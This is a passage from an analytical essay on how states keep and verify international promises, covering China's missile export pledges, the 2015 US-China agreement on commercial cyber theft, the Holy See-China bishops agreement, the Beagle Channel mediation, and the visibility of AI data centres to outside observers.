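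Roughly as Downs and colleagues would predict, China kept the part of the promise that was becoming easy to keep, and had more trouble with the part that required it to stop helping Pakistan, its close partner and India's rival.

The published list did not end the disputes. The United States went on sanctioning Chinese firms, and in September 2009 the State Department prepared a report on Chinese missile transfers for a meeting of MTCR members. According to The Washington Times (2011), the report referred three times to a "lack of political will" in China to stop the transfers. If that was right, unclear wording and missing laws were no longer the main problem. But the United States was China's main accuser, and it wrote the report to persuade other governments.

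The number of sanctions is also a poor measure of how often China broke its promises. In 1993 the State Department sanctioned China for exporting missile components, although the CIA believed it had shipped whole missiles. In 1996, according to press reports, the Clinton administration chose not to impose sanctions over anti-ship missiles for Iran. A year with few sanctions might mean Chinese companies were behaving better, or only that the United States wanted something else from China.

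China later applied to join the MTCR. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* reports that the application has remained under review because of concern that China does not carry out the guidelines effectively.

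## The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal business secrets to benefit other companies. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that Chinese break-ins had fallen steeply. Most of the fall came before the promise, but the agreement became a standard example of a promise that China had made under pressure and then kept. By 2018 an American official was accusing China of breaking it.

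### Two and a half years of pressure

American officials had discussed Chinese hacking for years without much public attention. In February 2013 Mandiant, a security company, published a report that traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Some of the hackers had made this easier by logging in to their own Facebook and Twitter accounts over the army's network, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). China's foreign ministry called the accusation irresponsible, but the heads of both congressional intelligence committees backed it. In May the Pentagon directly accused the Chinese government and military in its annual report to Congress.

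Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying then drew attention away from Chinese hacking, just as Obama was preparing to raise it with Xi at a summit in June 2013. *Redline Drawn* (2016), the FireEye study that reported the fall in hacking, says the leaks complicated any leverage the US government might have had. The leaks also damaged its moral authority. American officials held that spying for national security was legitimate and spying for companies was not, but few other countries drew that line. In May 2014 the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that Snowden had exposed American "hypocrisy and arrogance".

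That month the US Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for stealing from six American organisations in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The United States had never before charged another state's personnel with this kind of hacking. Wanted posters showed the men's faces and their online names, such as "UglyGorilla". Many people in Washington doubted that the charges would have any effect.

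On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for, or complicit in, large-scale theft of trade secrets by hacking. It also barred them from the country. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues noted six months later in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (2015) that the government had not yet used the order against anyone.

The United States threatened to use it shortly before Xi's state visit in September. Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, apparently gave a private warning in Beijing in late August. On 30 August *The Washington Post* reported that the White House was drawing up sanctions against Chinese individuals and state-owned companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Pacific Forum (2016) describes the leak as timed to force action before Xi arrived. About two weeks later Obama told American business leaders that he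 was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on relations if the two countries did not resolve the matter.

Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of legal and security affairs, to Washington for four days of private talks. Officials from the Treasury, which would have imposed the sanctions, attended one of the meetings, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting*. The talks ended with an all-night session. According to Fortune (2015), anonymous officials told reporters that the two sides had reached "substantial agreement" and that the Americans would hold back the sanctions to avoid overshadowing Xi's visit. The Chinese account in China Daily's *China, US gradually move to manage cyber dispute* (2015) mentioned an "important consensus" on cyber crime and treated the matter as law enforcement.

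At the Americans' request, China also reportedly arrested a few hackers before the visit. It did not announce the arrests at home, and the US government had not confirmed them by the end of the year, as Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*. The last stage therefore looked much like the sequenced approach, with sanctions held in reserve. But it followed more than two years of open accusation, so we cannot tell from this case what private talks alone would have achieved.

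### What the promise allowed

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the two sides agreed that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". This included trade secrets and other confidential business information, but the promise applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

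The agreement therefore still allowed spying for military or political purposes. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers it believed were Chinese had taken the records of 22 million people from its personnel office. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said he "kind of" saluted them for it. The theft would not have broken the agreement. This exemption suited the Americans, who wanted to keep the same freedom for their own agencies, according to The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018).

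Much stolen information has both commercial and national security uses. Plans for a weapon help both an army and the company that builds it, and medical or energy research may be worth money and also make a country more secure. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) gives these examples. It also suggests that the United States had not proposed the same rule to a UN expert group that year for a likely reason, which is that Washington expected China and Russia to block it.

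The words "knowingly" and "intent" made a breach even harder to prove. To accuse China of breaking the promise, the United States had to show that the hackers were Chinese, that the government knew what they were doing, and that someone intended a company to profit. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. Obama replied publicly that he completely understood, since he could not answer for every American either (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). He expected Xi only to show that the state was not sponsoring the theft and would act when it learned of any.

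Xi lost little face by agreeing. As The Diplomat's sceptical article *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) points out, his government had long said that it did not collect commercial intelligence, and he only added his own authority to that claim. Unlike Shevardnadze, who had to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, Xi did not have to admit any past theft, and the promise bound both countries equally. The agreement was still a concession in principle. According to Carnegie Endowment (2021), it was the first time any Chinese leader had recognised the American distinction between commercial and security hacking.

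The two governments also set up a hotline and agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cyber crime. Nobody had the job of checking whether the governments themselves were stealing. Obama said the question now was whether actions would follow words, and that he could still impose sanctions for past or future thefts. Xi asked the Americans to raise any concerns through existing channels and not to politicise the issue.

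### What FireEye counted

Clapper told a Senate committee within days that he was somewhat sceptical and that his agencies would have to look for evidence either way, as ORF's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* recounts. The best-known evidence came from FireEye, which reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it believed to be based in China or to serve Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 these groups broke into 262 networks, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. FireEye counted a compromise only if the hackers had entered the network from outside.

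FireEye published the monthly figures as a graph with a scale from 0 to 80, and readers have quoted different numbers from it. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the highest starting figure, more than 70 in April 2014, and the lowest final one, fewer than five in May 2016. MIT Technology Review also puts the peak at just over 70, but in September 2013. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* starts from 60 in February 2013. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith reads the graph as 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 from autumn 2015, in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016). Most of the disagreement disappears when the readings are put in date order.

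| Month | Active compromises, as read from the graph | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 | Mandiant's report |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | Aftermath of Snowden's leaks |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | Indictment of the five officers a month later |
| Start of September 2015 | About 10 | Leak of the sanctions plan; agreement later that month |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Second round of ministerial talks a month later |

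On these readings, about nine-tenths of the fall came before the agreement. FireEye's analysts dated the decline to mid-2014 and described the agreement as "one point amongst dramatic changes" already under way. They also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

The graph shows how many compromises were active each month, not how many began. If about 60 were active in each of the 17 months from February 2013 to June 2014, those months alone add up to about 1,000, yet FireEye found only 262 compromises in the whole period. It must have counted the same break-in again for every month the hackers stayed inside, on average for four months or more. So the line could fall because hackers broke in less often, or because victims found and removed them sooner.

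The count also covers more than the promise did, because it includes government networks as well as companies, and spying for any purpose. After the agreement, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In spring 2016 three of them entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, though FireEye saw no theft. Another group spent months inside an American technology company and began collecting files on navigation software, which an army or a competitor could have used. FireEye said it often could not classify such cases without knowing who ultimately used the data.

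FireEye could see only what its customers' equipment and its own investigators found. It had a good view of large American companies because more than half of the Fortune 500 were customers, according to *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017). Porter, who was FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, conceded that Chinese hackers might have become stealthier, turned to firms that did not pay for outside security, or stolen American secrets from partners abroad. FireEye's count would also have missed any group that changed its methods so thoroughly that the company no longer recognised it.

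### Why the hacking fell

Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant and new chief executive of FireEye, attributed the decline partly to embarrassment over his company's report and the indictment (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*). The report alone does not seem to have done much, because there were more active compromises in September 2013 than in February. The indictment fits the dates better, since it came in May 2014 and the decline began around the middle of that year. But the number of active compromises includes hackers already inside networks, so it usually starts to fall some time after new break-ins slow. The change may therefore have started before the indictment.

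The sanctions threat fits the dates less well, because the count was already down to about 10 when the *Post* published the leak. The April order could have contributed, and Reuters' report on FireEye's findings put the steepest drop in the summer of 2015. The threat probably explains the promise better than it explains the fall in hacking, because Xi wanted a successful state visit and sanctions could have spoiled it.

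James Lewis of CSIS told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement mainly because it was trying to modernise its army and reduce corruption. Some of the commercial hacking may have been officers' private business. The American indictment alleged that a state-owned company had "hired" Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. Xi had begun an anti-corruption campaign by January 2013, and in February 2014 he took personal charge of a new body for internet security. By January 2015 investigators were looking into 16 senior military officers.

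Xi's biggest change to the army's hacking units came too late to explain the decline. He put them under a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, when the count had already been low for months. A FireEye manager suggested that merging so many units might have caused an "administrative lull". That could help explain why the count stayed low in 2016, but only while the merger was under way.

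Goldsmith, who had been sceptical of the agreement, combined the two explanations. He argued that American penalties had not been heavy, so it was hard to believe that they had forced China to change. But he thought Xi had learned from the American disclosures what parts of his own army were doing, at a time when he was trying to bring it under control. John Carlin, the US official who oversaw the indictment, had similarly thought that not everyone in the Chinese government had known about the hacking or considered its consequences before the Americans exposed it.

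If Goldsmith is right, the case supports the management school of Chayes and Chayes, because the United States helped the Chinese government control its own hackers. But Chinese leaders may have known about the theft all along. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, imagined them telling the hackers to keep stealing what was worth stealing, but less obviously.

Other evidence suggests that some of the hacking moved elsewhere. Unnamed American officials told the *Post* that the indictment had shifted much of the activity from the army to the Ministry of State Security. The Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Among the groups FireEye tracked, one stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan,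 though it still used American servers. Another replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them. A third, which attacked chemical companies, changed nothing.

Greg Austin, a specialist in Chinese cyber policy, thought China had also become more selective. Its hackers used to copy everything they could reach and sort through it later, so hackers looking for a solar panel design could also take the company's prices. If they began to take only what they were looking for, commercial theft would appear to fall, although China might never have wanted the prices.

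Stealth probably does not explain the whole decline. Porter argued that theft on the earlier scale could not have continued without any victim or security company noticing. FireEye also had no commercial reason to invent a fall. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. The layoffs are limited evidence of a real fall, because a company that sells responses to break-ins would also lose business if hackers merely avoided detection. The heads of the CIA and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, also reported less hacking from China, and they had other sources. They worked for the administration that had made the deal, but in 2018 an official of the next administration confirmed the fall while accusing China of breaking the agreement.

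FireEye's vice president, Daniel McWhorter, said that the agreement was feasible for China because China had already changed direction. Downs and colleagues would have expected this. The promise may still have made it harder for China to go back. It also gave other governments a text to copy. Britain signed a similar agreement with China a month later, the G20 countries accepted the rule in November 2015, and Australia and Canada made their own agreements with China in 2017.

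### Private firms as scorekeepers

Since the agreement had no inspectors, companies such as FireEye provided the nearest thing to a public record of compliance. When their investigators find an intrusion in a customer's network, they compare the hackers' tools, servers and working hours with those in earlier cases. Hackers repeat these patterns, so after enough cases the investigators can attribute many intrusions to the same group and follow it for years. They can publish the number of intrusions without naming the victims.

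Governments find it harder than private companies to publish evidence of violations, as the dispute over the 9M729 missile showed. Much of the evidence of hacking is on the victims' computers. An American official could cite FireEye's count without revealing anything the NSA knew.

Porter mainly argues that a published trend protects an agreement from being discredited by isolated incidents. Three weeks after the presidents met, security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms. At the end of 2015 the US counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, said that he had "no indication" from American companies that anything had changed. Segal expected pressure for sanctions to grow if the hacking did not noticeably decline in early 2016. FireEye's report gave the administration an answer to its critics. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the American delegation to the June 2016 talks, said she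 told Chinese officials that the Americans were watching carefully and that "the jury is still out".

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers took the drop in break-ins as a sign that China was keeping its pledge. Segal objected in *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) that fewer break-ins did not prove compliance. Proving it would require knowing whether Chinese companies were still receiving stolen secrets, which FireEye could not see. A government could lower the count and still break its pledge by stealing less often and choosing its targets better.

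FireEye was also judging its own work, since it listed public exposure among the causes of the decline and its subsidiary Mandiant was responsible for the most famous exposure. Its 2016 study placed most of the decline before the agreement, but a year later Porter, who worked for FireEye, wrote that theft had declined steadily before the agreement and then dropped rapidly to nearly zero after it. Porter's account makes the agreement look more effective.

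The promise bound both governments, but FireEye's study tracked only Chinese groups. Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, but a Chinese official who remembered Snowden's leaks had no comparable published count of American intrusions to check that against.

Porter did not want companies to decide whether a state had broken a commitment. He argued that governments weigh other interests when they make such an accusation, and that they often excuse allies for acts they would prosecute if a rival committed them. FireEye could supply the numbers but could not make any government act on them.

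### The accusation of 2018

By 2017 Porter was describing behaviour close to the limits of the agreement. Chinese hackers were still stealing from makers of military and dual-use technology, which the agreement allowed. They were also taking health records and collecting business information that would probably help Chinese companies in negotiations. According to *Careful what you wish for* (2018), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, the rule's ambiguities created a "grey zone" around non-compliance.

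In July 2018 Lewis still said that most people thought the agreement was holding, but he warned that the growing trade war could end it (Mitchell's *CSIS' Lewis* (2018)). On 8 November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official who had earlier run cybersecurity policy at the White House, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He added that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 and that compliance was "not black and white" (Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking deal* (2018)).

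Both of Joyce's claims can be true, because the agreement prohibited a kind of theft and did not limit the number of attacks. He still defended the 2015 decision to accept a promise instead of imposing sanctions, and said it had had "a marked effect" on Chinese behaviour. When asked about imposing sanctions now, he said he did not think the moment for them had passed (The Hill's *NSA official*). The week before, the Justice Department had announced a wider campaign against Chinese economic espionage and charges against a Chinese state-owned company, a Taiwanese company and three Taiwanese nationals.

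Experts quoted in C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) linked the breakdown to the trade war, which gave China a new financial reason to steal technology. The trade war may also have weakened the threat of economic penalties, which China could avoid in 2015 by agreeing to stop the theft. Once the United States was imposing tariffs over many other complaints, Chinese leaders had less reason to think that limiting their hacking would spare them.

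The dates do not fit this explanation perfectly. Joyce said China's behaviour had worsened over the past year, so from about late 2017, but in mid-2018 Lewis was still describing the damage from the trade war as a future risk. Another possibility is that the army had finished its reorganisation and had better-trained hackers ready for new work. Joyce gave no public evidence that would show which explanation is right. He also spoke for a government that was in a trade dispute with China and had an interest in accusing it.

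More recent American assessments are pessimistic about what exposure achieves. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, deals with employees who steal their companies' secrets. It argues that after the United States began to investigate the Thousand Talents Program, through which China recruited experts working abroad, China hid this way of obtaining technology but did not give it up. The 2015 agreement covered such theft only if it involved hacking.

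In 2026 the US government accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)). The wording of the 2015 agreement does not clearly settle whether such extraction is prohibited, because a company that sends huge numbers of questions to a rival's public AI service and trains its own model on the answers may be taking something valuable without breaking into anything.

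David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that month that nobody could verify whether China kept any promise about AI. He may be too pessimistic about theft, because a company that is robbed often has a record of how it happened. But if a Chinese or American commander lets software make a decision that he promised to make himself, nobody would hire a firm like FireEye, because there would be no break-in to investigate.

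## The Holy See and China: an agreement without material leverage

In 2018 the Chinese authorities agreed with the Holy See, the Pope's government of the Catholic Church, to settle the appointment of bishops together. In April 2023 they moved a bishop to Shanghai without the Pope's consent. Unlike the United States in the missile dispute, the Holy See had no satellite launches or computers to withhold. In July Pope Francis appointed the bishop to the Shanghai post, and the Holy See's secretary of state complained publicly about how the transfer had been made. In the worked example above, criticism without a penalty (*s* = 0) stops a breach only if the government loses more in reputation than it gains from the breach. Chinese officials apparently did not expect to lose that much.

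### A secret text and two vetoes

China and the Holy See have had no diplomatic relations since 1951. Human Rights Watch (2026) estimates that there are about 12 million Catholics in China. They have long been divided between an official church and underground communities that stayed loyal to Rome. The official church answers to the Chinese Catholic Patriotic Association, which the Communist Party controls. For decades the official church consecrated bishops without the Pope's approval, and those bishops incurred excommunication.

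On 22 September 2018, the Holy See and China signed a provisional agreement on the appointment of bishops. They renewed it for two years in 2020 and again in 2022, then for four years in October 2024, as Vatican News' *Holy See and China extend Provisional Agreement on appointment of bishops* (2024) reports. Neither has published the text. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the secretary of state, told L'Osservatore Romano (2023) that it was confidential because the parties had not definitively approved it. He described its basic principle as consensus.

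In practice, according to Aleteia's *Chinese bishops* (2026), the Patriotic Association usually organises an election, the winner's name goes to Rome, and both sides announce the appointment on the day of the consecration. Each side has a veto, because the Pope can reject a candidate and the Holy See agreed to appoint nobody without the Chinese government's approval (Cardiel, *Vatican confirms two bishops ordained in China under agreement*).

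The two sides also describe the result differently. When the diocese of Haimen got a new bishop in October 2026, Rome announced a papal appointment and Beijing announced an approval by its own bishops' conference, which Rome does not recognise (InfoVaticana's *Nuevo obispo en China* (2026)). This saves face for both, since China can accept the Pope's decision without telling its citizens that a foreigner made it. But it means the two sides have never publicly agreed on who appoints bishops.

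The Holy See made a large concession at the start. In 2018 Francis recognised all the official bishops whom the Church had excommunicated, and he could not easily withdraw this recognition if China later broke the agreement.

### Appointments without consent

On 24 November 2022, 33 days after the second renewal, the official church installed Peng Weizhao, the bishop of Yujiang, as auxiliary (assistant) bishop of Jiangxi. The Holy See does not recognise Jiangxi as a diocese. Two days later, according to Vatican News' *Holy See* (2022), the Holy See expressed "surprise and regret". It said that the ceremony did not conform to the agreement and that local authorities had reportedly put Peng under long and intense pressure beforehand. It hoped that nothing similar would happen again, but did not say what it would do if something did.

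Something similar happened in Shanghai less than five months later. The Chinese authorities told the Holy See a few days in advance that they were transferring Shen Bin there from Haimen. The Holy See's spokesman told Vatican News (2023) that the Vatican had learned from the media that Shen had taken office, but would not say what it thought of the move. On 15 July the Holy See announced that Francis had appointed Shen. Parolin explained that Shanghai had been without a bishop for too long, that Shen was an esteemed pastor, and that the Pope had corrected the irregularity for the good of the diocese. He also called it "indispensable" that the two sides make every appointment, including transfers, by consensus.

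The interviewer asked whether the agreement covered such cases. Parolin replied that new situations would require "re-reading more closely what is written". Critical articles such as MercatorNet's *The Vatican-CCP compromise on the Bishop of Shanghai* took the interview as confirmation of a breach, but his answer leaves open whether the text mentions transfers. China had used a similar gap when it promised not to export missiles but kept exporting the parts. Because the bishops agreement is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it covers transfers, and the Holy See cannot quote a clause against China.

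Francis died on 21 April 2025. A week later an assembly of priests elected Wu Jianlin auxiliary bishop of Shanghai. The next day Li Jianlin won an election for bishop of Xinxiang, where the Holy See already recognised another man, Zhang Weizhu. Catholic News Agency (2025) called the elections unilateral, and AsiaNews, in *Despite the death of Pope Francis, auxiliary bishop elected in Shanghai* (2025), thought Beijing was testing the next pope. Cardiel notes that the Chinese side may have planned the elections before Francis died. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, approved both men that August.

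| Bishop | Post | Election in China | Pope's approval | Took office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Weizhao | Auxiliary, Jiangxi | None reported | None at the time | 24 November 2022 |
| Shen Bin | Shanghai | None reported | Announced 15 July 2023 | 4 April 2023 |
| Wu Jianlin | Auxiliary, Shanghai | 28 April 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Li Jianlin | Xinxiang | 29 April 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
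| Liu Hengping | Xiamen | 29 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 18 November 2026 |

The elections of 2025 look less serious now than they did at the time, judging by dates that come mainly from the Holy See's announcements and The Catholic Herald's *New Chinese bishop consecrated with papal approval* (2026). Peng and Shen took office before the Pope had approved them. Wu and Li waited for papal approval, as Liu did in an ordinary case a year later. Aleteia counts no unilateral appointment since Shanghai. The election in Xinxiang was still provocative, because it presented the new pope with a candidate for a post he did not consider vacant.

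### What patience has gained

The Holy See first defends the agreement by pointing to the split in the Chinese church. Before 2018, every consecration without papal approval added a bishop whom Rome considered illegitimate, and the two churches could have separated permanently. Vatican News credits the agreement with bringing all of China's bishops into communion with the Pope.

Appointments have also become more frequent. Aleteia counts 21 up to mid-October 2026. Francis made 14 of them in about six and a half years, and Leo made seven in 17 months. Even so, 68 of the 145 dioceses Rome counts have no bishop, partly because the Chinese government draws the boundaries differently and recognises only 106 on the mainland.

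In July 2025 Leo abolished two old dioceses and created a new one, Zhangjiakou, to match the Chinese government's diocesan boundaries. That September the government recognised two underground bishops from the abolished dioceses, one as an auxiliary bishop and the other as a retired bishop. The retired bishop, Cui Tai, had been in and out of detention since 1993, according to ACI Prensa's *China reconoce a dos obispos "clandestinos" pero estaría suscitando tensiones entre católicos*. Chinese authorities reported that the auxiliary had sworn to uphold the church's independence and "Sinicization", the policy of bringing religion into line with Chinese culture and party ideology. Some underground Catholics circulated pictures of both bishops as turtles to accuse them of cowardice.

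Angelus News' *Centennial of Chinese bishops highlights tension over sinicization, Rome ties* reports that Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who handles the Vatican's relations with states, said in October 2026 that the agreement's imperfections "are evident" but that the Holy See would persevere. It has good reason to. Asialink's *Pope Leo’s China test* says that China has broken the agreement several times, but that Chinese Catholics might face greater duress if the dialogue ended. The United States lost some satellite business when it sanctioned China over missiles, whereas a withdrawal by the Holy See might harm the people it wants to protect.

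### What silence has cost

Human Rights Watch notes in passing, as a criticism, that no pope has ever used the veto, even after China appointed bishops unilaterally. If Chinese officials expect the Pope to approve whomever they choose, they give up no control by asking him. That would also explain why the unilateral appointments stopped after 2023, since officials would have no need to bypass him.

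This criticism is hard to test because the two sides exchange names in secret. If the Pope objected to a candidate and Beijing dropped him, nobody else would know. The public record is consistent with either a veto that works in private or one that has never mattered. A single known case of China withdrawing a name would strengthen the defence considerably.

The more painful criticism comes from underground Catholics. Human Rights Watch interviewed experts and nine people outside China who had first-hand knowledge of Catholic life there. One former member of an underground church said that officials arrested priests and told them, "The Vatican has ordered you to join the Patriotic Association." The Holy See had given no such order, and its 2019 guidelines recognised the choice of clergy who could not register in good conscience. If the account is right, Chinese officials were using the Pope's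 moral authority against the people who respected it most. An expert who had interviewed dozens of Catholics in China said they felt that "the Vatican is also coming after them".

Joseph Zen, the retired bishop of Hong Kong, has called the agreement an "incredible betrayal". In 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, warned that the Vatican would endanger "its moral authority" by renewing it. Both remarks appear in LifeSiteNews' *Pope Leo approves new bishop in false Chinese 'Catholic' church* (2026), which is hostile to the agreement. Pompeo's government had its own quarrels with China, so the Holy See had some reason to discount his advice.

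Human Rights Watch mainly criticizes the agreement for making repression easier and helping officials press underground Catholics into the official church. The agreement can hardly be the main cause of the repression. Xi announced the Sinicization campaign in April 2016, more than two years before the signing, and officials have also applied it to Protestants, Muslims and Tibetan Buddhists, who have no such agreement. The agreement probably gave officials another argument to use on Catholics. The Chinese government rejects the report and calls Human Rights Watch "consistently biased against China", according to the American radio station WHMI.

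The Holy See has complained more readily about appointments than about the treatment of believers. In 2020 Parolin rejected the word "persecution", though in his 2023 interview he mentioned a confined bishop, Ma Daqin, and hoped that Shen would help to resolve Ma's position. Local authorities in parts of China now keep children out of churches, and since December 2025 all clergy have had to hand in their travel documents. Leo said in 2025 that he was listening to Chinese Catholics who had lived with "some kind of oppression", but that he would continue the existing policy in the short term (Sunday Examiner's *Pope Leo XIV signals openness to revisiting Vatican-China deal* (2025)). Aleteia's *Leo XIV gives his 1st address to Church in China* (2026) describes his first address devoted to the church in China, in November 2026, as mostly about Chinese culture and unity with Rome.

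Vatican diplomats may well be raising the cases of detained priests and barred children in private, but underground Catholics cannot tell these appeals from silence unless the appeals produce results.

### A mediator whom both governments invited

Another pope had much quicker success with two military governments in South America. In December 1978 Argentina was about to invade islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of the continent, that an arbitration had awarded to Chile. John Paul II offered to mediate and sent Cardinal Antonio Samoré, and Argentina called off the attack. Samoré travelled between the two governments for a fortnight, and on 8 January 1979 their foreign ministers signed the United Nations' *Act of Montevideo* (1979), in which they asked the Pope to mediate and promised not to use force. Time reported that they also promised to reduce their military build-up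 along the border.

The Argentine generals ruled an overwhelmingly Catholic country, so if they had attacked after the Pope's appeal, they would have had to justify it to their own citizens and soldiers. Alles (2011), in *De la Crisis del Beagle al Acta de Montevideo de 1979*, analyses the start of the mediation as a "two-level game", in which leaders bargain with a foreign government and with groups at home at the same time. The generals may also have hesitated because a war with Chile could have gone badly.

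The settlement took much longer. After 19 months of inconclusive talks the Pope put forward his own proposals, and Chile accepted them in January 1981. Keesing's (1981) records that Chile's ruler, Augusto Pinochet, said the proposals were not entirely satisfactory but that Chile had accepted them because of the Pope's "moral force". Crediting the Pope let Pinochet make concessions without seeming to make them to Argentina, so he lost less face. He also had less to lose than the Argentines, because the arbitrators had already decided for Chile.

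Argentina sent the Vatican serious objections to the Pope's proposals in March 1981. The next month Argentina and Chile each arrested some of the other's citizens, and Argentina closed the border. In January 1982 Argentina announced it was ending the treaty under which the two countries took disputes to court, according to Laudy's chronology. The junta never accepted the Pope's proposals. It lost the Falklands War to Britain that June, and an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office in December 1983. Six weeks later the two countries signed a declaration of peace and friendship, and on 29 November 1984 they signed a treaty at the Vatican. Samoré had died in February 1983 (Agenzia Fides' *40 years after the Beagle conflict*).

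The Pope's moral authority seems to have helped stop a war between Argentina and Chile within days, but in four years it could not make Argentina's junta accept terms it disliked. It did keep the two countries talking until Argentina had a government that wanted to settle. The United States also maintained its demand over the Krasnoyarsk radar until after the leaders who had rejected it were gone, but it could withhold arms agreements, and the Pope had no comparable leverage.

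### What moral authority depends on

The Beagle mediation had several advantages that the Holy See lacks in China, so we cannot tell from these two cases which advantage mattered most. The clearest advantage is an audience that the target government cares about. Hall (1997), in *Moral Authority as a Power Resource*, argues that moral authority in medieval Europe helped define the social order and tame a violent class of knights, whose military strength could then be used for other purposes. A pope without an army could influence these knights because they believed in what he represented.

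Unlike Argentina, China has few Catholics, fewer than one person in a hundred, and an expert told Human Rights Watch that the authorities treat ties to foreign churches as a matter of national security. Still, the Pope's approval is useful to the Chinese government because it wants Catholics in one church that it can supervise, and many of them would not follow a bishop whom the Pope rejected. This is the nearest thing to leverage that the Holy See has, and it depends on Chinese Catholics trusting the Pope. If his silence leads underground Catholics to conclude that he has abandoned them, his approval will become less useful to Beijing too, so silence has a practical disadvantage as well as a moral one.

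Moral authority also depends on looking impartial. John Paul II had no claim to the islands himself, but in China the Pope is a party to the dispute because he is defending his own power to appoint bishops. His complaint about Shanghai may have been justified, but he was clearly not a neutral judge. Archbishop Li Shan of Beijing, who heads the Patriotic Association, can reply that Chinese Catholics value "independence and self-management", and many non-Catholic Chinese citizens would probably find that reasonable.

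Consistency matters because it lets others predict what an objection will lead to. The Holy See objected to the way China filled the post in Shanghai and then approved the man who filled it. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that the next objection would end the same way. To avoid this, the Holy See could announce in advance that the Pope will not appoint anyone who has already taken office without his consent, and keep to that even when the candidate is a good one. It would not need to punish every breach. The diocese might then go without a recognised bishop for years, which is presumably why Francis did not do this. The Holy See could introduce such a rule more easily when the agreement comes up for renewal in October 2028 than in the middle of a dispute.

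Finally, moral authority helps more when the parties have invited it. Argentina and Chile had asked in writing for the Pope's help, so neither could easily dismiss his proposals as foreign interference, though Argentina still refused to accept them. As far as is publicly known, China agreed to consult the Pope only about bishops, so he speaks uninvited when he raises the treatment of children or detained priests. Most moral appeals about AI are also uninvited, including the Pope's encyclical. Neither the United States nor China has asked anyone to judge whether it is keeping the Shenzhen understanding. If they disagreed about what counts as human involvement in a military decision, they could jointly ask a third party to propose a definition. Each might find it easier to accept a definition from a mediator than from the other, as Pinochet found it easier to accept terms from the Pope than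 from Argentina.

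## What one government can find out about another's AI work

Even if the United States and China agreed on a mediator's definition of human involvement, each would need evidence before it could complain that the other had broken its promise. The amount of evidence available depends mainly on what the promise covers. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can see almost nothing of an officer's decision inside a command post.

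### What outsiders can see

A training run, the computation that creates a large AI model, keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for months. The chips use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how visible computing sites of different sizes are. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd on a satellite image because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre container.

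The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which found every site above that size and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out that a government has hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

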